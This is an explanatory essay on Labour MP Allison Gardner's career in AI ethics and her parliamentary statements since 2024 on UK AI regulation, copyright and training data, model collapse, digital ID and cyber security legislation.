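# Allison Gardner MP's parliamentary statements on UK AI regulation since 2024

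## Gardner's career before Parliament and UK AI regulation in 2024

Allison Gardner, a former researcher in AI ethics, has been the Labour MP for Stoke-on-Trent South since 4 July 2024, when she took the seat from the Conservative Jack Brereton by 627 votes. Before the election she taught data science at Keele University, co-founded the campaign network Women Leading in AI, and advised the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses whether treatments and technologies are good value for the NHS. She now sits on the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (the Committee), a cross-party group of MPs that examines the work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which leads on AI policy.

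British AI law was unsettled when Gardner entered Parliament. The new Labour government had promised to legislate on the most powerful AI models but planned to leave nearly every other use of AI to existing regulators. Gardner had written about AI law and worked with several of those regulators, so the later parliamentary statements can be compared with this earlier work.

### From bioinformatics to AI ethics

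Gardner came to AI through biology. She taught science in secondary schools and in 2016 completed a PhD in bioinformatics, the use of computing to study biological data, at the University of Manchester. In her thesis, she characterised mutations linked to amyloid, the clumps of misfolded protein found in diseases such as Alzheimer's, and built a model to predict such mutations. The systems she later criticised also make predictions from past data, but their errors can deny people university places.

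According to Response-ability.tech's conference biography, *Dr Allison Gardner*, she taught bioinformatics at Keele, directed the science foundation year and researched the use of machine learning to predict disease. She later ran the university's degree apprenticeship in data science. *Allison Gardner*, a profile from ForHumanity, which designs audits for AI systems, lists her work on technical standards with the international and British standards bodies and on the P7000 series, a set of ethics standards from the engineers' professional association IEEE. She focused on P7003, the standard on algorithmic bias, which Response-ability.tech describes as a framework for algorithmic impact assessments, or structured checks on whom a system might harm and how. Such standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. The ForHumanity profile also lists Gardner as a member of the executive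 committee of Labour Digital, so her involvement with the party predates her election to Parliament.

Gardner co-founded Women Leading in AI in 2018, according to Finding Ada's *Dr Allison Gardner*, a profile from a group that promotes women in science. The following year the network published ten recommendations, which the consultancy Best Practice AI set out in *Women Leading in AI puts forth 10 principles for responsible AI*. The network wanted the government to regulate the deployment of AI much as it regulates medicines, and to set up an AI regulatory function that could audit algorithms, investigate complaints and issue fines. It also wanted mandatory impact assessments for systems with a significant effect on individuals. Public bodies would have to tell people when a machine had made a decision about them, how it had reached the decision, and what would need to change for the outcome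 to be different. These were the network's positions, and Gardner may not have held all of them. They went well beyond anything the UK had enacted by 2024.

### The AI and Digital Regulations Service

At NICE, Gardner was a senior scientific adviser on AI and worked for the AI and Digital Regulations Service. This is an advice service for developers who make AI and digital tools for health and social care, and for "adopters", the organisations that buy or use them. It exists because the route to approval "can be slow, complex and difficult to navigate", in the words of the Health Research Authority's *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Regulations Service*. Four national bodies share that route:

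- The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates the product itself, where software counts as a medical device.
- The Health Research Authority (HRA) covers research and the governance of data used in it.
- NICE assesses clinical and cost effectiveness. It is an evaluator more than a regulator.
- The Care Quality Commission (CQC) regulates the organisations that provide care.

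A company whose software looks for signs of cancer in scans has to meet the MHRA's rules on devices before it can sell the product, and it needs HRA approval for a study on NHS patients. NICE may then assess whether the software is worth the money, and the CQC inspects the hospital that installs it. Meeting one body's requirements does not mean the developer has met the others'.

The service kept these jobs separate. NICE's *One stop shop for AI and digital regulations* explained at the launch that the service gathered the four bodies' guidance on one website and answered individual enquiries, with funding from the NHS AI Lab, a health service programme for AI. During the pilot it was called the multi-agency advisory service, and NHS England's *The multi-agency advisory service (MAAS)* described it as, to its knowledge, the first cross-regulatory service of its kind in the world. The news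 site HTN, in *NICE announces new "one-stop-shop for AI and digital regulations"* (2023), reported the public launch that June. Gardner (2026) later told MPs examining a cyber security bill that even this modest degree of joining up was "incredibly difficult".

### Published views before the election

Much of Gardner's published argument draws on events in August 2020. With school exams cancelled because of the pandemic, Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used an algorithm to award A-level grades, which decide university entry. The algorithm combined teachers' rankings of their pupils with each school's past results, so a strong pupil at a school with a weak record could lose grades. For small groups it relied more on teachers' assessments, which were usually more generous, and small groups are more common in private schools. Students protested in the streets, and the government abandoned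 the grades within days. The same month, after a legal challenge, the Home Office suspended an algorithm that sorted visa applications.

Gardner's September 2020 article *Don't write off algorithms* praised several low-risk uses of AI, including some by public bodies: street lights in Glasgow that respond to footfall and air pollution, drones that inspect 7,200 miles of power lines, and a scoring system for MOT garages (which test the roadworthiness of cars) that had halved enforcement visits. None of these systems makes decisions about individual members of the public. She also wrote that "Sometimes AI should not be a solution", and that the technology was not good enough to use safely for grades and visas.

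Gardner wrote in the article that new laws could help, but that they move slowly, attract lobbying and fall behind the technology. She proposed a quicker measure, the "AI Infomark", an idea from Women Leading in AI. Any government website, app or document that relied on AI would carry a visible mark, with a link to an explanation of how the system worked and its risks. People who knew about a bad system could object to it, as the A-level students had, and the prospect of objections would make departments more careful.

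Gardner, Smith and colleagues were firmer about the need for law the next year in *Ethical funding for trustworthy AI* (2021), which proposed that research funders should require applicants to submit a "Trustworthy AI Statement" setting out how their project would meet recognised standards. One of the paper's examples was an American algorithm, applied to more than 200 million people, that selected patients for extra care using past spending as a stand-in for medical need. Because less money is spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the algorithm cut the number of Black patients it selected by more than half. This required no intent, and the bias disappeared once the choice of measure was corrected. Gardner and colleagues argued that the many published sets of AI principles were not enough to prevent such failures "in the absence of statutory requirements", and that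 the UK had yet to develop meaningful AI-specific legislation. They presented their funding proposal as a nudge that would need a wider regulatory framework around it. I think the two pieces are compatible only if the nudges are read as a stopgap rather than a substitute for law.

Gardner set out her position most fully in *Responsibility, Recourse, and Redress* (2022). Recourse here means a way to challenge a decision, and redress means putting right the harm it did. Gardner credited Ofqual with being open about its algorithm, and pointed out that the A-level students were unusually well placed to contest their results. They were academically able, many had supportive families, and they all got their results on the same day. She then described a hypothetical person whose disability support is cancelled by an algorithm. A junior administrator signs off the decision but defers to the computer,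 which is known as automation bias, so in practice the algorithm's output determines the outcome. The claimant may be ill or short of money, and may not know that an algorithm was involved. Gardner wrote that people "cannot challenge what they do not know to exist".

The example exposes a weakness in data protection law. Article 22 of the GDPR, which Gardner and colleagues had discussed the year before, protects people from significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In the disability case a human signed the form, so the claimant would have to show that the signature was a formality. Gardner thought that AI principles, standards and regulations all neglected recourse and redress. The journal issue's *Guest Editors' Introduction* (2022) summarised the remedy as designing both AI systems and AI regulation around the citizen, on the assumption that things will go wrong.

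In a 2020 Response-ability.tech interview (*Dr Allison Gardiner*), Gardner also called poor diversity in the technology workforce "one of the fundamental reasons" for algorithmic bias. She warned that hospitals must keep their senior clinicians and prevent deskilling as they adopt AI.

All of these pieces came out before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Their examples are systems that score, sort or predict, mostly in public services. They are a good guide to Gardner's views on an algorithm in a benefits office, but not to her views on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

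### How the UK regulated AI in July 2024

The UK had no general AI law when Gardner took her seat. The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, sorts AI systems by risk and sets rules for them across the whole economy. The UK instead regulated AI at the point of use, with existing regulators applying existing laws in their own sectors. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) dealt with AI in medical devices, the Information Commissioner's Office with personal data, and the Financial Conduct Authority with banks and insurers.

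The previous Conservative government had set out this approach in a white paper in March 2023. It gave regulators five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and "contestability and redress". The last is close to what Gardner had asked for in 2022. But the principles had no statutory force, and regulators had no legal duty to apply them. Gardner and colleagues had complained of this weakness in 2021. Labour kept the approach. In a written answer in September 2025, UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a DSIT minister repeated that "most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use".

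The argument for this arrangement is that the MHRA knows more about medical devices than a new AI regulator would. The argument against it is that some products fall outside every regulator's remit and others fall under several, which is the problem the NHS service was trying to ease. General-purpose models are even harder to regulate this way, because the same model can draft a legal letter, summarise a patient's notes and write computer code, and no sector regulator is responsible for the model itself.

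The government set up the AI Safety Institute for those models within DSIT in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. AISI tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyber attacks or biological weapons, and researches how to make them safer. It is not a regulator. In July 2024 it depended on voluntary agreements with the companies and had no legal power to demand access to a model or stop its release.

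Labour's 2024 manifesto went further, pledging binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech of 17 July 2024, which set out the new government's programme, was more tentative. It said ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on those developers, but the accompanying list of bills did not include one on AI. The promised AI bill would have covered only a few developers of frontier AI, and not algorithms such as those used in benefits offices. The minister's answer of September 2025 did not mention the bill.

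### Gardner's roles and the kinds of parliamentary record

Gardner is a backbencher, an MP who is neither a minister nor an opposition spokesperson. She joined the Committee on 21 October 2024, according to Beyond the Vote's *Allison Gardner*, and was still questioning ministers there in July 2026. She also co-chairs the all-party parliamentary group (APPG) on AI, according to the official register of January 2026, and has chaired the APPG on digital identity. APPGs are informal groups of MPs and peers with a shared interest and no official powers. Centre Think Tank's *Dr Allison Gardner MP interview* (2026) introduced her as still an adviser to NICE and a lecturer at Keele, although Gardner spoke of her work for the regulations service in the past tense that year.

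A backbencher can argue, ask questions and vote, but she cannot make the government bring in a bill. Her arguments, questions and votes are not equally good evidence of what she believes.

Speeches are the best evidence because an MP chooses the subject and the words, and Hansard, the official record, prints them. MPs give many of their speeches in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where a minister replies and MPs do not vote on policy. Gardner spoke there in the *Technology Sovereignty* debate in March 2026. With no vote at stake, MPs can speak more freely there, though a member of the governing party still has reason to phrase a criticism as a request for reassurance.

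Written questions show what interests an MP but reveal less about the MP's views. An MP sends a question to a department, which publishes it with a minister's answer giving the government's position. In the question answered in September 2025, another MP asked what assessment DSIT had made of "the potential merits" of an independent AI regulator. A supporter or an opponent of such a regulator could have used this stock wording.

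Questions at Committee hearings are weaker evidence of a member's views than speeches, because members often test a witness with an argument they do not share. Sometimes, though, they state an opinion before asking the question, and that opinion is as good evidence as a speech. Members agree the Committee's reports collectively, so a report that Gardner signed up to may contain compromises.

Votes are the hardest to interpret, because party managers, called whips, tell MPs how to vote on most government business. In July 2024 Labour suspended seven of its MPs from the parliamentary party for defying the whips over child benefit limits. A Labour MP who votes with the government on a data bill may agree with it, or may have objections that are not worth a suspension. A vote against the whips would be much stronger evidence of the MP's views. An absence is very weak evidence, since MPs miss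 votes because of illness, travel or an arrangement with the whips, and Hansard does not record the reason.

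## September 2024 to July 2025: public services, copyright and training data

Gardner first spoke in the Commons on 2 September 2024, in a debate on technology in public services. Following the custom for first speeches, she spoke mostly about her constituency and only briefly about AI. She said that diagnostic technologies, particularly in radiology, could save hours of work, but that they "do not and should not replace human oversight". She wanted transparency, accountability and regulation on a "safety first" principle, and she wanted the people who use a technology and those it affects to be fully involved in decisions. She did not call for a new law or regulator.

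Gardner also warned of "biased risk assessment models for child welfare and benefit fraud", but did not name any. The best-known child welfare model is probably the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a county in Pennsylvania uses to score reports of suspected neglect. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the tool's scores with staff decisions. If the county had followed the scores alone, the share of reports it investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. Staff, who could overrule the tool, reduced the gap to 9 points. If Gardner had this tool in mind, the finding also supports what she said about human oversight.

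Two cases are likely candidates for the benefit fraud example. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because its risk model counted foreign nationality against them, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. In June 2024 the Guardian reported that an algorithm at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions had wrongly flagged 200,000 people for possible fraud and error. Two thirds of the housing benefit claims marked as high risk were legitimate, according to a speech in TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 14*, the record of a later bill committee. The Dutch case fits the word "biased" better, because the British figures show that the algorithm was often wrong but not that it was wrong more often about some groups than others.

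### The case for protecting creative work

In December 2024 the government opened a consultation on copyright and AI. British law let researchers copy protected works for non-commercial analysis, but companies needed permission to copy them in the UK to train commercial models. Ministers preferred a new text and data mining exception that would let developers train on published works unless the rights holder opted out.

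Gardner opposed a copyright opt-out in a Commons debate on the creative industries on 27 January 2025. She agreed with most critics that it was unfair to artists, but spent more of the speech arguing that it would also be bad for AI developers.

In an argument printed in Parallel Parliament's *Creative Industries* (2025), Gardner drew on her PhD, for which she had built a small, high-quality dataset rather than a large one from whatever she could find. The model worked better than expected, and she had believed ever since that the quality of data matters more than the quantity. She compared British creative work to gold. If the UK discovered vast gold reserves, it would not give them away in the hope that the recipients would invest in the country. These reserves might also be finite, because researchers had predicted that developers would use up all public human-written text between 2026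 and 2032. If artists gave up or moved abroad, developers would have to train on the output of other models, which she called "fool's gold". The result would be model collapse, the loss of quality and variety that can follow repeated training on AI-generated data.

The comparison with gold is weaker than the rest because a songwriter, unlike someone who gives away gold, can still sell a song that a developer has copied. The songwriter loses the licence fee, and perhaps sales to people who settle for the model's imitation.

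Gardner asked the government to keep the existing copyright framework and make developers seek licences, with a possible exception for academic research. She wanted the framework to cover every generative model marketed in the UK. She also wanted developers to disclose their training data in a form that artists and regulators could use, so that artists could seek redress. Her 2022 argument about redress had concerned benefit claimants, and she now extended it to artists.

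Gardner's demand about models marketed in the UK was the most far-reaching, because it would have closed a gap in British copyright law, which mainly covers copying that happens in Britain, while most large models are trained elsewhere. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the maker of an image generator, but during the trial it dropped its main claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in the UK. In November 2025 the High Court rejected Getty's fallback argument that the model itself was an infringing copy.

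### Running out of text, and model collapse

The dates in Gardner's speech match a forecast in *Will we run out of data?* (2024), by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI. The paper estimates the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Its central estimate is that the largest training sets will reach that size around 2028. When Gardner told MPs that "we could run out next year", she was quoting the early end of the forecast's range.

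The first year of that range is now almost over. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in April 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, some of them synthetic, which is roughly an eighth of the estimated stock. Developers now rely more on synthetic data and on reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. Neither needs much new public text. The stock may still run out within that range, but Gardner also claimed that scarcity would hinder innovation, and frontier models have kept improving quickly through 2026.

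The evidence on model collapse is more mixed. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) is the standard demonstration. The researchers trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. Rare material disappeared first, because any finite sample of text leaves out some unusual things, so the next model treats them as less likely and produces even fewer. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture led to a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. But when the researchers kept 10% of the original human text in each round, the models got only slightly worse.

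Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues followed this up in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). They pointed out that people do not delete the old internet each time a new model comes out. In their experiments with text, images and molecules, models deteriorated when synthetic data replaced the earlier data, but not when it was added to it. They could also prove this for a simple statistical model, linear regression. If E is the error due to noise after the first round, then after n rounds:

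- with replacement, the error is n × E, and grows without limit;
- with accumulation, the error never exceeds (π²/6) × E, or about 1.64 × E, because each round adds less than the one before.

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues argued in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) that even when only 1% of the training data is synthetic, it can, in some settings, stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. The effect seems to depend on how good the synthetic data is and how carefully developers filter it.

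Gardner's claim that models degrade when they train on their own output is correct if they train only on that output. The speech left out this condition, and in practice developers keep their human data. The experiments show that this existing data is valuable, but not that developers need a constant supply of new novels and songs to avoid collapse, although they do need new writing to keep a model up to date.

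Her view that data quality matters more than quantity has better support. In *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023), Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft trained a small model on about 7 billion tokens of carefully chosen material, and it wrote code better than many much larger models. But about a seventh of that material was AI-generated, so high-quality data need not be human data, as the gold argument assumes it must be.

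### Does regulation inhibit innovation?

Near the end of the January speech, Gardner rejected the idea that "regulation inhibits innovation", saying, "It simply does not." She based the claim on her experience as a researcher and AI ethicist, and cited no studies. She repeated it in an article for PoliticsHome in November 2025.

The claim is wrong when put that strongly. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, found that after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, about a third of the apps on Google's store left and the arrival of new ones fell by half. The law reduced innovation, though the privacy gains may have been worth it. Gardner's own proposal also suggests that regulation can do harm, since there would be little reason to consider exempting academic research from licensing if licensing did not harm research. It is much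 easier to defend the narrower claim that good rules can raise standards and make people more willing to use a technology.

The best opposing case on copyright came a week later, at a joint hearing of the Committee and the Culture, Media and Sport Committee on 4 February 2025. Vinous Ali of the Startup Coalition, which represents about 4,000 start-ups, told MPs that founders compare countries before choosing where to build. The US has a "fair use" doctrine that developers rely on, and Japan, Singapore and Israel have permissive rules. Ali said that small companies, unlike large ones, could not pay for licences or keep up with disclosure rules. Ali also objected to applying British copyright rules to models trained abroad, saying that developers might then be unable to deploy their models in the UK at all (Culture, Media and Sport Committee and Science, Innovation and Technology Committee,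 *Oral evidence*, 2025). This objection applies directly to Gardner's demand about models marketed in the UK, and the January speech contains no answer to it.

Others at the hearing had replies to parts of this case. Caroline Dinenage, who chaired the culture committee, said fair use was not settled in the US. Matt Rogerson of the Financial Times argued that a blanket exception would give British start-ups no advantage, because technology giants anywhere could use it too. James Smith, whose company Human Native AI brokered licences, said it was working with a very small British start-up that already licensed its data. These replies make the cost of licensing look smaller, but they do not address the worry about deployment.

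### Gardner's questions at the hearing

Gardner asked mostly about practicalities. Sebastian Posth, founder of the rights management company Liccium, had described a standard for computing a short code from a file's content. Sharing a file can easily strip out labels stored inside it, but with this standard, anyone holding a similar copy can compute a similar code and look up the owner's wishes in a public register. Gardner asked whether the same method could label AI output, and how a "bog standard user" scrolling through videos would see the label. Posth answered that a social media platform could compute the code for each upload and check it for a flag. He did not say how the user would see the label, and the chair moved on.

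She then raised with Sajeeda Merali of the Professional Publishers Association an objection from the composer and campaigner Ed Newton-Rex that knowing a company has taken your work is no use if you can do nothing about it. Merali replied that transparency had to come with licensing and enforceable copyright. Gardner also suggested to Rogerson that an opt-out might skew the data available for training and so reduce its quality. This is a fair concern, but it applies at least as much to the licensing system she preferred, under which developers could use only works whose owners had agreed. When she asked the composer Max Richter how he checked whether anyone had misused his music, he said, "There is really nothing I can do."

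The two committees later sent ministers a joint response. *MPs respond to AI, copyright consultation* (Mann, 2025) reports that they wanted fair payment for creative work and practical measures on transparency. Gardner had said similar things, but the response was a collective document.

### The Data (Use and Access) Bill

The Data (Use and Access) Bill covered many uses of data and did not originally address copyright. Peers led by Baroness Kidron added copyright rules for AI developers, which the government removed. On 7 May 2025 ministers offered two clauses of their own instead. New clause 16 required, within 12 months, an economic assessment of the four options in the copyright consultation (Parallel Parliament, 2025). New clause 17 required a report on the use of copyright works in AI development.

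Gardner spoke in support of the bill. According to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025), she noted that new clause 17 divided AI developers into individuals and micro, small and medium-sized businesses, but seemed vaguer about copyright owners. The minister, Chris Bryant, intervened to say that this was not intentional and that the report would cover both groups in the same detail. Gardner then asked about individual creators, micro creative businesses and small publishers. She also raised the TikTok videos that imitate David Attenborough. Bryant personally favoured action on personality rights, which would protect a person's voice and likeness, but said that the government would need to legislate "in the round". Gardner spoke about deepfakes again in 2026.

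She repeated the argument about model collapse, this time telling MPs that 18% of the content on Spotify was AI-generated. The figure appears to be a slip. The previous month Deezer, a different streaming service, had reported that 18% of its new uploads were fully AI-generated, which does not measure the share across its whole catalogue.

Gardner wanted a narrower definition of scientific research than the government did. Data protection law gives researchers more freedom to reuse personal data, and the bill extended its definition of scientific research to commercial work. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Committee, had proposed tighter wording in amendments 37 and 38. Gardner backed them in the speech because they would close a loophole for companies that present commercial AI development as science. When the Lords tried to narrow the definition, the Commons rejected the change on the ground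 that it "would not be appropriate" to restrict the meaning, as UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* records.

Amendments 41 to 46 concerned automated decisions, the subject Gardner had written about most before the election. She called Article 22 of the UK GDPR "close to my heart" and said that amendment 46 included "very welcome additions", but she declined to back the amendments. She thought they read more like secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under an Act.

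This looks like a retreat from her 2022 position, though the bill gave her part of what she had wanted. It treated a decision as fully automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement", which helps claimants whose cases a junior official merely rubber-stamped, and it gave people a right to contest such decisions. But it dropped the general presumption against fully automated significant decisions and kept the tighter restrictions only for sensitive data, such as health records. People also still have to find out that a machine was involved, which was the problem she had stressed in 2022.

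### Gardner's votes on copyright

Just before Gardner's speech, the Scottish National Party MP Pete Wishart urged Labour MPs to support new clause 2, a Liberal Democrat proposal, telling them it was "no good just saying all the right things". The clause would have made ministers require operators of web crawlers and general-purpose AI models with links to the UK to comply with British copyright law, wherever the training took place. Gardner had asked for something very similar in January. She did not mention the clause in her speech, and she voted against it. It failed by 88 votes to 286, and no Labour MP supported it, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Data (Use and Access) Bill Report Stage* (2025).

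The Lords then sent the Commons a series of amendments on transparency, which was another of her January demands. On 14 May the Commons rejected the first of them, 49B, by 294 to 168. TheyWorkForYou's *Data (Use and Access) Bill CCLM* (2025) lists Gardner as absent, along with 109 other Labour MPs. Bryant argued against a later version in Westminster Brief, saying that the bill did not change a word of copyright law and that the government already supported payment for creators. MPs rejected amendment 49D on 22 May by 195 to 124 (Beyond the Vote, *Data Use and Access Bill*, 2025) and 49F on 3 June by 317 to 185 (Beyond the Vote, *Motion to Disagree with the Lords in their Amendment 49F*, 2025). The party totals for those two days do not show how Gardner voted. On 10 June she voted with the government to reject 49F again and offer alternatives, a motion that passed by 303 to 189 (TheyWorkForYou,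 *Data (Use and Access) Bill*, 2025).

Gardner voted against something like her own proposal on foreign-trained models the one time she could have voted for it. Votes like these are whipped, so they do not prove that she had changed her mind. She may have accepted the government's promise to bring in a fuller law later.

The bill became law on 19 June 2025. The last concessions included a duty on ministers to publish a progress statement within six months, according to the Labour MP Vaz (2025). The deadline for the economic assessment was also cut from 12 months to nine, as the law firm Hogan Lovells (2025) noted. In its report, published in March 2026, the government dropped the opt-out as its preferred option but did not choose a replacement. This left the existing copyright framework in place, as Gardner had asked, but without the licensing and disclosure rules she wanted to add.

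### Misinformation and labels on AI content

The Committee published *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* on 11 July 2025, after an inquiry prompted by the riots of summer 2024. False claims about the identity of the man who murdered three girls in Southport had spread widely online before the violence. The Committee concluded that the Online Safety Act, the main law on harmful online content, would have made little difference even if it had been fully in force, because it did not deal with algorithms that amplify legal but harmful falsehoods. It recommended visible labels on AI-generated content and legislation to cover generative AI platforms.

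Gardner had told the February hearing that unlabelled AI videos were "one of the big problems" on social media, and she asked about labelling AI content again on 17 July, six days after the report came out. In its October reply to the Committee, the government accepted many of the report's conclusions but declined to introduce new legislation on generative AI, saying the Online Safety Act already covered AI-generated content. Onwurah disagreed. The Act does not require anyone to label AI-generated content.

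## October 2025 to December 2026: digital identity, policing, health data and cyber security

In September 2025 the government announced a national digital ID, held on a smartphone, which people would have to use to prove their right to work when they started a new job. Gardner, who chaired the all-party parliamentary group on digital identity, supported the ID but did not want it to be compulsory.

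On 13 October Gardner asked Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, to reconsider making digital ID compulsory. She wanted people to have a non-digital alternative, which would also be useful if the IT failed. She also wanted them to have control over their data through a "decentralised or federated" design. Kendall agreed only to the second request. The data would be federated, meaning each department would keep its own records, but the ID would be mandatory for right-to-work checks.

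Gardner tried again with Ian Murray, the minister for digital government, at a Committee hearing on 19 November. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's transcript, *Digital centre of Government* (2025), records her warning that ministers were backing themselves "into a corner". She argued that people would choose to use the ID if it was as good as ministers said. Murray replied that over 90% of Danes had signed up to theirs voluntarily, which rather helped her case. He promised another route for people who could not use a digital ID, but Gardner had wanted one for anyone who preferred not to use it.

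She also asked what "federated" meant in practice. Murray said that a department checking whether someone could drive would ask the driver licensing agency and get a yes or no, without seeing the rest of the record, and that the citizen could see who had asked. He did not answer her question about whether the data would stay in the UK. Gardner also asked whether people could use one of the 43 accredited private providers instead of the government's system. Emily Middleton, a senior DSIT official, said she expected those companies to have a role but could not yet say what it would be.

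On 8 December MPs debated a petition against digital ID with nearly 3 million signatures. In her speech, printed in Parallel Parliament's *Digital ID Debate* (2025), Gardner said that she had audited algorithms and processes used to develop identification systems, and that she was worried "with that in mind". She was worried about identity theft and about falling public support, which she put down partly to scaremongering. She had handed over paper copies of her bank statements, utility bills, passport and driving licence for a car loan. A digital wallet could send the lender a one-time link to view the documents without downloading them. The lender could still photograph the screen, so Murray's yes-or-no answers would protect her better. Gardner did not say what her audits had found, or whether the software that matches a face to an ID photo works equally well for everyone. The second omission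 is odd because she had written so much about bias.

Another MP in the debate made the best objection to the federated design, arguing that a single identifier would link all the government's databases wherever they were stored. Onwurah, the Committee's chair, thought that digital hygiene across government was too poor to support a mandatory scheme. Josh Simons, the Cabinet Office minister, took no interventions. In his reply, printed by Westminster Brief, he promised a consultation, a vote in Parliament on the legislation and no central database. He also said he was proud that the government was "not leaving it to private companies", a less encouraging message for the private providers than Middleton's. He did not offer to drop compulsion, but ministers dropped it in January 2026. Gardner had asked for this three times, and many other people had also called for it.

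### One cyber regulator or many

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill extends existing cyber security rules for essential services to data centres and to companies that run other organisations' IT. Gardner sat on the committee of MPs that examined the bill in detail, and on 3 February 2026 she questioned witnesses through most of the day.

Gardner told three of the regulators that she had worked for the NHS AI and Digital Regulations Service and for several regulators, and knew the "joys and frustrations of cross-regulatory working". Businesses had complained of dealing with as many as 14 regulators and getting conflicting guidance. She asked whether a single cyber regulator would be a good idea, and for the benefits as well as the challenges, but did not give her own view.

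The regulators were against it, for slightly different reasons:

- Ian Hulme of the Information Commissioner's Office, which already covers the whole economy, said that a single regulator would have to concentrate on the highest risks and might leave some sectors thinly covered. Sector regulators also know their industries better.
- Natalie Black of Ofcom, the communications regulator, expected "a race to the bottom", with minimum standards that could apply everywhere.
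- Stuart Okin of Ofgem, the energy regulator, had just given MPs an example of what specialists add. Much energy equipment has no screen and works quite differently from office IT, so Ofgem publishes a 335-page supplement to the general cyber guidance.

Black accepted that moving between regulators was hard on companies, and said that Ofcom and others were looking for a way to let companies report each incident only once. That would address part of the complaint without merging regulators, but it would not resolve conflicting guidance. Stewart Whyte of NHS Greater Glasgow and Clyde, who reports data breaches to both the Information Commissioner and the Scottish Government, told Gardner that a single place to report would help.

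Gardner raised that problem with the minister, Kanishka Narayan, and asked who would make sure the regulators aligned with each other. Narayan said that government departments oversaw their own regulators and that the Secretary of State would report on the whole system every five years. A company given contradictory instructions could not wait that long, but Narayan did not name anyone who could resolve them sooner.

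Later in February the Conservative Ben Spencer proposed new clause 7, which would have required the government to publish proposals for a single reporting channel within 12 months. Gardner called it "laudable" but thought the deadline too tight, because the NHS service had still been "ironing out all the glitches" after three years. Spencer replied that the clause required an assessment rather than a finished system. His argument was the stronger one, because if joining up regulators takes many years, planning should start early.

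Gardner's experience matters more for AI than for cyber security, although she did not draw the connection in these sittings. The UK regulates AI at the point of use, so it relies on many regulators giving consistent advice about the same technology. In a written answer of January 2026, published by UK Parliament, the minister Narayan agreed that collaboration between regulators was "key". Another answer published there shows that DSIT wrote to 19 regulators that month asking each for a plan on AI. (Neither question is known to be Gardner's.) The NHS service had to join up four bodies, which makes six pairs that might disagree, while 19 regulators make 171. Most of those pairs will rarely deal with the same product, but the NHS service also had advantages that the 19 lack, including dedicated funding and a single sector to cover.

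The case against a single cyber regulator also applies to AI, because a new AI regulator would have to divide its limited attention across the whole economy too. Gardner's experience is therefore a better argument for giving someone the power to settle conflicts between regulators than for replacing the regulators.

### Boards and supply chains

Gardner asked several witnesses whether the law should require companies to make a board member responsible for cyber risk. An annual survey had found that fewer boards were taking responsibility for it. Jill Broom of the trade body techUK said there was "an argument for it" but wanted to test the idea with techUK's members. Richard Starnes, a security specialist, favoured making executives personally liable. Gardner thought making an individual liable would cause problems, and asked whether the company could be accountable instead, with a named board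 member in charge. She also worried about the burden on very small firms that regulators might designate as critical suppliers.

Gardner had more trouble getting an answer about liability from two industry witnesses, Stuart McKean and Chris Parker. McKean had described a British company that manages a client's IT using an American cloud provider, which raised the question of whether the British company is responsible if the cloud fails. Gardner later asked Parker who should be liable when a breach causes harm. Parker called it a harder question and compared it to corporate manslaughter, which became a specific offence only after years of pressure following fatal disasters. He expected a legal requirement eventually, but not in this bill. Gardner called it "the old problem" of responsibility spread along a supply chain.

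The problem is much the same when a hospital buys an AI tool that one company has built on another's model. Gardner asked a related question when she put it to Ben Lyons of the security company Darktrace that using AI in cyber security might combine two sets of risks. Lyons said that AI helped to detect attacks faster and that his company made its output understandable to users. He did not discuss who would pay if the AI missed an attack.

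### The sovereign AI fund

Technology sovereignty is, roughly, a country's ability to keep using the technology it depends on regardless of what foreign governments and companies decide. In a Westminster Hall debate on 10 March 2026, printed in Parallel Parliament's *Technology Sovereignty Debate*, Gardner welcomed the government's £500 million sovereign AI fund but asked how it would differ from past initiatives. She also asked who would receive the money, what priorities and value judgements would guide those decisions, and who would audit the results, including after the funding had ended. She wanted support for smaller British companies and warned against "being dazzled by big promises with big tech", particularly foreign firms.

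She also complained that people used "technology", "digital" and "AI" as if they meant the same thing. The distinction has practical consequences. An electronic patient record is digital and a chip factory is technology, but neither is AI. If an AI fund can pay for both, auditors will struggle to tell whether it has worked.

Narayan said the priorities were new kinds of computing hardware (especially chips for running models), new model designs, AI for science, and "embodied" AI such as self-driving cars. He defined sovereignty as "strategic leverage", which a country gains first by having enough of the critical inputs, then by having several suppliers, and finally by making the important things itself. When Onwurah asked whether a large language model had to be British, he said there was no "binary answer". His answers did not address Gardner's points about auditing or her request for definitions.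 In a letter to Narayan on 31 March, Onwurah (2026) wrote that he had addressed only some of her own questions. Kendall (2026) launched the fund on 16 April in a speech published as *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*.

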